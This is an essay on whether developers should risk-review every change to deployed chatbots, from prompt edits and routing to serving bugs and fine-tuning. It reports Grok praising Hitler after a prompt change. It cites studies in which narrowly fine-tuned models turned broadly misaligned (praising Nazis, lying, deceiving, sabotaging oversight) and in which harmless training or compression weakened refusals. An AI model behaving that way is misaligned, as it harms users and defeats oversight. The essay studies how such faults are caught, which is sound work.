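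Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds into the bot, which unexpectedly brought back old instructions that it no longer meant to use. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

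xAI's explanation doesn't make clear what review the code update had passed or how much the weekend edit contributed. But the remedies from May were too narrow. One line that xAI blamed told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published history of Grok's prompts. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

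xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is a fair description of what the company had changed, but the model still mattered. A model with different training might have refused to write such posts under the same instructions, and Musk himself complained that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. A review of a prompt therefore needs to test the prompt and the model together.

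A week later, xAI edited the prompts for its new model, Grok 4, to fix two faults. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025) quotes the company's announcement that it had adjusted the prompts and shared the details. Both faults would have lasted longer if xAI had needed a long review for every edit.

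### Moving ChatGPT users to GPT-5

A developer can also change what users receive by switching them to another model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it began retiring eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, with no notice period. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes the release notes, in which OpenAI told users that old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task.

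With GPT-5, a router chose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each message, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and what the user had asked for, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). On launch day the router was broken for several hours. Sam Altman wrote in a post, reproduced by Willison (2025), that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

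OpenAI had reviewed GPT-5 as a flagship, so its release would count as reviewed, but many of the complaints were about losing GPT-4o. One user quoted by Willison had relied on it for creative work, roleplay and "emotional nuance". Even a safer model can be a bad surprise for someone who depends on the old one, especially mid-conversation. To review the swap properly, OpenAI would have had to test how it affected those users as well as how well GPT-5 performed.

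Altman announced a partial reversal the next day. By 12 August all paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Free users did not get it back. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. The company's reason was that just 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000.

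OpenAI has since become more careful about giving users notice of changes. In May 2026 it gave 30 days' warning for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its model release notes. It still changes defaults but now discloses quite small swaps. For example, on 26 October 2026 OpenAI warned in its *ChatGPT release notes* that some paying customers might see GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in a preset for work tasks.

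### The safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's stated reason was that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

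Users who had chosen GPT-4o objected when they noticed the switching later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system, which worked message by message, and that each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", according to the statement in Willison (2025). OpenAI had announced the change more than three weeks earlier, but it did not tell users when a switch happened, so those who had not read the blog post got no notice unless they asked.

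The safety case for routing people in crisis to the newer model became stronger in October. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations involving severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance and 52% fewer in those involving self-harm and suicide. The experts agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

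These results don't measure how often the router picked the right messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than nine in ten switches would be mistakes. OpenAI's router also covers more common kinds of distress, which would improve the ratio, and the company hasn't published its error rates. Still, a sensible safety measure can annoy many people who were never in danger, such as a novelist writing a scene about grief.

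Switching a conversation to another model by mistake usually does much less harm than giving a suicidal person a bad answer, so OpenAI had a good reason to accept many mistaken switches. Its reason for not labeling switches was weaker. A visible notice might upset someone in distress, but OpenAI could have tested that. A review of the router should have measured how often it switched by mistake and compared different ways of telling users.

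### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip and tries to provide the same quality on each. In August and September 2025, three faults in this serving system accidentally made some of Claude's answers worse, while the model's weights stayed the same.

The largest fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August a routine change to how traffic was shared among servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got repeated poor answers while others noticed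 nothing.

The stray Thai and Chinese characters in English answers came from a misconfiguration that was live for about eight days. An attempted repair exposed the remaining fault. The software that runs Claude picks each token (a word or part of a word) from among the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, because different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results.

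Anthropic's tests missed the faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test score may hardly change. The scores also varied a lot by chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic adjustment. Anthropic has since built more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

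Anthropic told users about the faults in stages. A notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September described the faults as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be accurate for the month as a whole, but few readers would have guessed that 30% of Claude Code users had been affected. Anthropic gave a fuller account on 17 September, when it marked the incident as resolved in *Model output quality* (2025).

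### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that users experienced as one general decline.

| Change | Live | Purpose | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Weaker answers unless they changed the setting |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster restarts | A forgetful, repetitive assistant |
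| Limits on answer length added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Worse code |

Testing had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent. Anthropic decided that the shorter waits were worth it and explained the change inside the product. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after a month. Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, so more testing of the model's ability would not have helped much. Most users had kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, which suggests that the default matters a great deal.

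The deletion of old reasoning was a programming error. The software should have cleared the reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept clearing it at every turn. Claude continued working without the earlier reasoning behind its actions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic, engineers needed more than a week to find the cause because the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

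The tests of the length limits were too narrow, and many Anthropic employees were using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic did not publish what share of users any of the three changes affected.

### How outsiders can detect a silent change

Users' complaints helped expose the faults in both Anthropic cases, but complaints caused by a real fault are hard to tell apart from the usual ones. A more rigorous method is to send the same questions to the service and to a reference version of the model, then check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

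If the developer has published the weights, a tester can run the reference model independently. The weights of ChatGPT's and Claude's main models are private, so the tester needs answers saved earlier or the same model from another supplier. Using another supplier could have worked in August 2025, when misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall but only 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service.

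A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester needs many answers. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of answers wrong and a faulty server doubles that to 20%. If *p* and *q* are the overall error rates before and after the change, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

This gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table shows the shares affected by Anthropic's routing error and, for comparison, a change that affects everyone.

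| Share of requests affected | Overall error rate | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | about 200 |
| 16% | 11.6% | about 5,900 |
| 0.8% | 10.08% | about 2.2 million |

An amateur could detect a bad system prompt in an afternoon, but hardly anyone outside the company could use error rates alone to detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. The formula also assumes that each answer is independent, but a tester whose requests keep going to the same server might see the fault every time or never. Faults with distinctive symptoms are much easier to find. If normal English answers almost never contain Thai characters, a few answers that do are strong evidence of a fault.

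Users can also look for changes in their own records. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 uses of tools. She found that Claude had become quicker to edit code, less likely to study it first, and shallower in its reasoning. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's explanation did not confirm every claim, but the symptoms matched closely. Such records come from real work in the product itself. That mattered here because Claude Code's faults did not affect Anthropic's API (the connection through which other companies' software uses the model), so a test of the API would have missed them.

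Such an audit can mislead because the user's work may also have changed, and harder projects could make the same model look worse. Neither method identifies the cause of a change or shows whether the developer reviewed it.

### Dated snapshots

Customers who use a model through an API can often protect themselves by choosing a dated snapshot, which keeps the same weights until the developer retires it. They can then test the next version before they switch. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available in the API and promised advance notice before retiring it there, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

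Ordinary ChatGPT users had no such protection, and their old conversations moved to newer models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a temporary option for organisations to keep selected older models while they adapt. So the people who use a chatbot for personal advice, who may be most sensitive to a change in its personality, have the least control over when it changes.

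A snapshot also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers stay the same. Anthropic's server faults changed the answers of models whose weights had stayed the same, so a customer using a fixed version could still have received worse answers. A fixed version keeps its old faults, too. After OpenAI found that GPT-4o gave more undesired answers to people in crisis, another company could still build a companion chatbot on it. Keeping such a model available may be acceptable for software that sorts invoices, but a developer should think harder about keeping it available for emotional support.

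### Launches or ordinary software changes?

Software companies already control routine changes. A colleague approves the code, automated tests run, a small group gets the new version first, and engineers reverse it if something breaks. Most serving changes should go through this process. They are meant to leave the model's answers unchanged, so a risk review would have little to examine. A safety committee would probably have approved Anthropic's traffic adjustment of 29 August. Continuous tests on the live servers would have had a much better chance of finding the fault.

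The argument for counting prompt edits and routing rules as launches is much stronger, because staff make them to change what users receive. In January 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality through a system prompt update, which has its own entry in OpenAI's model release notes. Users would have noticed the same difference if OpenAI had retrained the model instead, so it would be odd to require a review for one method and not the other. The same reasoning applies when a developer moves people to another model, even one it has already reviewed for other uses.

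The main objection to reviewing prompt edits before release is that it would delay urgent fixes. OpenAI first responded to ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025 by editing the prompt, and xAI fixed Grok 4 in the same way. In an emergency, a developer could release an edit as soon as a second person approved it, then finish the tests within a few days. It would need to record these exceptions, because otherwise staff might treat every edit as an emergency.

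A rule based on intention would still miss accidents like Grok's July update, since xAI meant to change some code and not the bot's politics. To catch such accidents, software could compare the full text that the old and new versions send to the model before each release, and stop the release if the texts differed unexpectedly. This check would probably have exposed Grok's outdated instructions. It might also have caught Claude Code's missing reasoning, but only if a test session had been idle for an hour.

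Reviewing deliberate prompt changes seems manageable. After the April 2026 faults, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. The promise covers only Claude Code. The tests mostly measure quality, so a risk review would also need tests for flattery, political bias and the treatment of people in distress.

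## Whether every change should be reviewed

A more ambitious proposal than Anthropic's is that developers should put every change to every model through a risk review before release. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Small changes can cause large harm.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which changes will do so.
3. A review would catch a useful share of the harmful ones.
4. The cost of reviewing everything is bearable.

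The argument depends on all four premises. If experts could pick out the dangerous changes in advance, a developer could safely skip most reviews. If reviews rarely caught anything, or used up all the experts' time, reviewing every change would do little good even if the danger were real.

### Small changes can cause large harm

The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

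The size of the effect depended on the questions. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had chosen after seeing interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out this difference in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and use 240 prompts of their own. They also found the effect in GPT-4o. The copy trained on insecure code did worse than a copy trained on secure code on all six of their benchmarks, by 23 percentage points on deception.

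*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, extended the finding beyond code. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. All the incorrect sets caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car advice, the model responded to a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. This matters because a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, and because developers use reinforcement learning in their own updates.

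Later work makes the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 openly available models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. It appeared late in training, usually after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, so stopping early often avoided it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then resist further bad training, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

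#### Harmless training and compression

Developers try not to train on bad advice, so experiments with harmless data are more relevant to ordinary updates. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two small models on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their refusal of dangerous requests, though less than harmful data did. The effect can be much larger, as in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), where fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87%.

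After this training, the audio models could still detect harmful requests internally but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation for text models, in which fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that leads to a refusal. If this is right, a developer can damage a safeguard without teaching the model anything dangerous.

Even the misalignment that researchers attribute to bad data may partly come from fine-tuning itself. *Position* (2026), a call for stronger evidence in this field, describes training on two harmless datasets, after which 4.5% and 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned. Another group had reported 4.0% after training on insecure code. These results weaken the theory that bad examples teach a model to be generally bad. They also add to the case for reviewing updates that contain no bad examples.

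Compressing prompts can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examines a method that saves computing power by turning a long prompt into a shorter internal form. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each of four models refused with and without compression. Refusals of safe requests stayed near zero.

| Model | Compression method | Refusals with full prompt | Refusals with compressed prompt |
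|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely, has more mixed effects. It usually makes models less safe, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that it can weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate compression sometimes leaves a model at least as trustworthy as before.

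#### How closely the experiments resemble a real update

A company's own update differs from these experiments in several ways. Researchers often train on one narrow subject with every answer wrong, while a developer combines many kinds of data and usually includes safety training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data were artificial and that real post-training may be longer and broader. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice in their data was wrong, but for code the share had to reach three-quarters. When they trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Many of the experiments on refusals also used small open models, which may have weaker safety training than ChatGPT or Claude.

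The closest evidence from a real product is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by OpenAI's models to an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. One reward signal for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but during training these mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality as in answers with it. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which probably reinforced the pattern. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

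The case shows that a narrow reward in a developer's own training can change a model's behaviour far outside the reward's intended use. Goblins are harmless, but a reward that mildly favoured flattery or false reassurance might have spread those behaviours in the same way.

Small changes clearly can cause large harm, but nobody has published how often they do. A sceptic can fairly object that researchers went looking for striking failures and that thousands of uneventful updates never become papers. The experiments also don't cover every kind of small change. They used little training, but they altered weights, rewards or the form of the prompt, so they give no reason to think that correcting a spelling mistake in a menu is dangerous.

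### Nobody can tell beforehand which changes are dangerous

Rules based on computing power, the amount of data or elapsed time assume that bigger changes are riskier, but there is strong evidence against using size alone. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained one copy of each of four large models on secure code and another on insecure code, using the same recipe for both. The insecure code reduced alignment in all four models, yet measuring computing power could not have distinguished those copies from the ones trained on secure code.

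The amounts of data and computing power are also tiny. Suppose each of 6,000 training examples is 500 tokens long and the original model learned from 10 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning adds 3 million tokens, about one for every 3 million in the original training. If computing power is roughly proportional to tokens, this fine-tuning uses about a millionth of the computing power needed to reach the European Commission's one-third threshold.

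The size of an update does matter when the training data stay the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment usually increased as a model learned a bad dataset more thoroughly. None of the training schedules tested let the model learn the data equally well with much less misalignment. Twice as much training on the same bad data is therefore probably worse, but a small amount of one dataset may be more dangerous than a large amount of another.

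#### What the 2023 study of ChatGPT showed

The time between two versions is also a poor guide to what has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

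Many people took the study as proof that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, replied that it showed a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. A model may still be able to solve a problem but need a slightly different prompt. Narayanan, quoted in VentureBeat's *Not just in your head*, also argued that the researchers had mistaken mimicry for reasoning on one task. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

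This criticism is a good reason not to treat the study as a measure of intelligence, but it does not justify skipping reviews, because changes in behaviour still affect users. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explained in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that changed behaviour can break a working product much as lost capability would.

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger reversal more recently, when they tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026, two months apart, under one API name that OpenAI can point at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, and notes that few studies of drift establish how small a change they could detect. Chen and colleagues did at least ask the same version the same questions twice. Its answers differed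 in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another, so a difference of that size between two versions may not reflect a real change.

#### Prediction and comparison

Researchers are trying to predict the effects of training data before training on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that runs the proposed data through the existing model and summarises the resulting internal activity. Adding that summary to the model's internal activity while it answers test questions gives a rough preview of how training might change its answers.

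Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's activity before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between test questions after fine-tuning. This could help testers choose revealing questions, but it leaves at least half of the variation unexplained and does not show whether a whole update is safe to release.

After training, a developer can compare the old and new versions of a model, which researchers call model diffing. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after bad training, narrowed these to 1,000 and tested each by turning it up or down. They then narrowed the list to ten, one of which corresponded to toxic characters in fiction and other texts. This feature was already more active when 5% of the training data were bad, a level at which the ordinary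 tests showed no misalignment. The researchers warn that this was an easy case because they already knew what fault to look for.

A simpler method gives answers from both versions of the model to another language model and asks it to describe the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved form of this method performed about as well as a method based on the models' internal features. Such methods could help find faults nobody has thought to test for, but a person must still decide which differences are harmful.

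The second premise is therefore true of judgments made from a short description of the change or from its size. It is less true once the new version exists and staff can spend an hour comparing it with the old one. People can also predict some risks from the kind of change. They could know that rewarding a model for users' approval deserved careful testing without foreseeing the exact fault in the April 2025 update. The evidence supports a quick test of every new version but does not show that every version needs the full review.

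### How much a review would catch

GPT-4o's April 2025 update is the obvious counterexample to the third premise, because OpenAI reviewed it and released it anyway. But one failure does not show that reviews are useless. Judging them requires knowing what share of faulty updates they stop, and no developer has published that figure.

Simple tests should catch some of the faults described above. A reviewer who sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 with and without prompt compression would almost certainly notice refusals falling from 96% to 37%. Refusals are easy to test because reviewers know they matter and a model can score thousands of answers.

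The usual tests can miss other faults. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were ordinary. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models looked safe on standard questions but could still misbehave when the prompt resembled a coding task.

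The experiments are small and artificial, as the researchers point out, but the basic situation is realistic because developers normally mix any bad examples with many good ones. A company that notices a fault, retrains the model and repeats the same test may have fixed the fault or only made it harder to find.

The choice of test matters in more ordinary cases as well. *SoK* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on text other than code made the programs they wrote less secure, though the programs worked as well as before or better. Those models would have passed a review that checked only whether the code ran. Rao and colleagues found that a standard test of harmful requests showed little sign of a problem, even though their models were giving harmful answers to innocent questions.

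Rare faults are hard to detect even with the right test. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 300 independent conversations has a 74% chance of missing it. With 3,000 conversations, the chance falls to 5%. Such a fault will show up quickly in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but only after some of them have been exposed to it.

Developers could measure how well their reviews work by deliberately submitting faulty updates, much as airports send inspectors through security with fake weapons. After the fault that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer again. The reviewer found the bug using Claude Opus 4.7 and the full set of relevant files, but did not find it with Opus 4.6. A single retrospective test proves little, but regularly planting faults would show how often reviews catch them.

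Until someone publishes such results, the third premise is reasonable for harms that a developer already measures and speculative for others. Reviewing more changes with the same tests would mostly catch more faults of known kinds. That could still be worthwhile, since a known kind of fault, such as weaker refusals, can do serious harm.

### What it would cost to review everything

The cost side has the least public evidence, because developers do not publish how many hours a review takes. A simple inequality at least shows what one would need to know. Reviewing a kind of change is worthwhile when

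*p* × *c* × *H* > *K*

where *p* is the chance that the change has a serious fault, *c* is the chance that the review catches it, *H* is the harm this prevents and *K* is the cost of the review, including delay.

As an invented example, suppose one change in 100 has a serious fault, and preventing the harm is worth 500 days of expert work. A full review takes 40 days and catches half the faults, so its expected benefit is only 0.01 × 0.5 × 500 = 2.5 days. An automated check catches only a fifth of the faults, but it is worth doing because it takes half a day and has an expected benefit of one day. If preventing the harm is worth 10,000 days instead, the full review's expected benefit rises to 50 days, which is more than the 40 days it takes. A developer might therefore reasonably give a new tone of voice a light review and a new reward signal a full one.

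Expert time is limited. If a developer makes 200 changes a year and each full review takes 40 days, it needs 8,000 days of expert work. A team of ten experts who each work 200 days a year can supply 2,000. The developer could hire 30 more, but experienced testers who know a model's habits well are hard to find quickly. Without them, it would have to cut each review to ten days or let a backlog build up.

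Reviewing every update quickly may be worse than reviewing fewer updates with more time for each. Testers who must approve four updates a week have little time to investigate a sense that something is slightly wrong, and managers learn to expect approval by the end of the week. No good public study measures how much accuracy AI reviews lose when they are rushed, so this concern is based on how people usually work under deadlines.

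Automated tests are the best way to limit the cost of reviewing every change. The main misalignment test in Schreiber and Goldstein's study needed only 720 short answers per model, which another model scored. A developer could run a similar test on every new version without asking an expert to read most of the results.

Tests that are easy to run still create a lot of work when they raise false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a harmless update, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. Staff can either investigate nearly two-thirds of harmless updates or require stronger evidence before counting a test as failed, which means missing more real faults. Repeating a failed test with new questions helps because a false alarm will usually not recur.

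Model judges make mistakes too. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two judges on 100 answers and found only moderate agreement. That level of agreement is good enough for deciding which updates a person should examine, but not for automatically approving an update that might harm people in distress. So developers can probably bear the cost of automated tests for every deliberate change to a model's behaviour, but probably not the cost of a full expert review of each one.

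### When the fix is itself a change

A strict rule that every change must pass review first is hardest to justify when the current version is already harming people. OpenAI responded to the flattering update with a prompt edit on Sunday night and a rollback that began on Monday, and both affected hundreds of millions of users. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to leave the flattering version in place while it reviewed the fix.

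Defenders of the rule can reply that emergency changes are also risky. GPT-6 Astra became colder when Pulipaka and colleagues told it to put accuracy first, so an engineer who writes a similar instruction in an emergency might replace one harm with another.

Whether a fix should wait for testing depends on whether the delay would do more harm than releasing it. If the current version is encouraging people to stop taking medication, even a day's delay may be worse than a fix that makes replies slightly cold. If the model just mentions goblins too often, the company can wait for the tests. OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to its coding product, but the change was not urgent for anyone's safety.

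Rollbacks and prompt edits also need different treatment. An old version already has test results and weeks of experience with real users, which is better evidence than most new versions have at release. A developer could approve a rollback in advance by keeping the previous version ready and repeating the automated tests whenever the software around it changes. In an emergency, staff would then only need to decide whether to roll back.

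This advance approval should not become permanent approval of the old version. The model OpenAI restored had its own faults, which deserved a review once the immediate danger had passed.

A new prompt has no such record, so it needs a second person's approval and a few hundred automated test conversations, some with simulated users in distress. These tests should take about an hour. The edit should then expire after a few days unless it passes a proper review. An expiry date is better than a promise to review the edit later, because the fix lapses if staff forget the review. Before the edit expires, someone must decide whether to renew it, replace it or return to an older version.

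The fast route should be available only when a version in use is already causing harm or is about to. A commercial deadline would not qualify, nor would removing a safeguard because users found it annoying.

### Three rules for deciding what to review

#### Review everything

This rule accepts all four premises. The strongest argument for it is that the people who decide whether a change is small often want to release it. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, and xAI did not expect a code change to revive Grok's old instructions. If every change needs a review, nobody can avoid one by calling an update a minor improvement. An auditor can also easily check compliance by comparing the list of changes with the list of reviews.

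A rule that every change must be reviewed is plausible if a review can be short, because automated tests are quick and easy enough to run on almost anything that might alter the model's behaviour. If every review takes weeks of expert work, the developer will probably do the reviews badly or stop making useful improvements. The rule also depends on staff knowing that they have made a change, so it misses faults that start by accident.

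#### Review what is material

Supporters of this rule reject the second premise. They think a developer can tell, well enough to be useful, which changes are likely to be dangerous. Most also reject the fourth, because they expect that fully reviewing every change would waste scarce expertise. A good tester who spends a month on a new reward signal will probably prevent more harm than one who spends it on 20 corrections to the wording of a menu.

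The experiments support a materiality rule only if it uses the right evidence. A rule based on computing power would miss nearly all the fine-tuning described above. A better rule would consider the kind of change and how the new version performs in a quick comparison with the old one. New reward signals, new training data and changes to how the model handles vulnerable users could always go to full review. The developer would still be making a judgment, but with information about the model's behaviour.

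#### Review on a fixed schedule

Under this rule, a developer reviews the whole product on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, regardless of what has changed. Supporters can accept that nobody knows which changes are dangerous, but they reject the fourth premise because they think a review before each change costs too much.

A regular review can catch faults that build up over several updates, come from a combination of changes or start by accident. One example is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". OpenAI first clearly noticed it in November 2025, when the word had become 175% more common after the release of GPT-5.1, but the frequency did not seem alarming. The company found the cause only after its use had grown again in GPT-5.4, by which time GPT-5.5 was already in training. A scheduled comparison with a version from before GPT-5.1 might have shown the trend earlier if it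 had covered word choice.

Scheduled reviews are slow to catch faults. If faults start at random times and reviews take place every 90 days, the next review will come an average of 45 days after a fault starts, far longer than the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use. A schedule is therefore a poor substitute for testing changes before release, but it is a useful addition to either of the other rules because it also covers changes that nobody knows about.

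## How nuclear power, medical devices and aviation sort changes

Nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft also change after a regulator has approved them, and American regulators don't require approval for every change. Each industry has a materiality test and a written procedure for applying it. Many of the details deal with problems that have already come up with chatbots, such as small changes that add up, trials on live systems and unintended faults.

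### Nuclear power

Before a company can run a reactor in the United States, it must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report. It describes the plant's equipment and procedures and includes calculations of what would happen in various accidents. A plant may run for decades, and the company must update the report as it replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and redoes calculations.

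A regulation called 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which changes the company can make without asking first. In practice there are four steps:

1. Check whether a more specific rule applies. Emergency plans, for example, have their own. Any change to the technical specifications, which are part of the plant's licence, needs the NRC's approval.
2. Screen the change. If it could impair a function that the safety report describes, it goes on to an evaluation.
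3. Evaluate the change against eight criteria. If it meets any of them, the company must get a licence amendment before going ahead.
4. If it meets none, make the change and keep a written explanation of why it did not need approval.

Screening is deliberately strict. According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors, the size of a harmful effect doesn't matter at this stage. A change with both good and bad effects still goes to evaluation, and so does one that staff can't confidently call harmless. A new part that does the same job as the old one usually screens out.

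Staff must also look for indirect effects. A safety report may describe a pump without mentioning its bearings, but new bearings could still make the pump less reliable. The NRC warns its inspectors that a word search of the report might miss such effects.

#### The eight criteria

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the company needs approval if a change would do any of the following (the first three items combine two criteria each):

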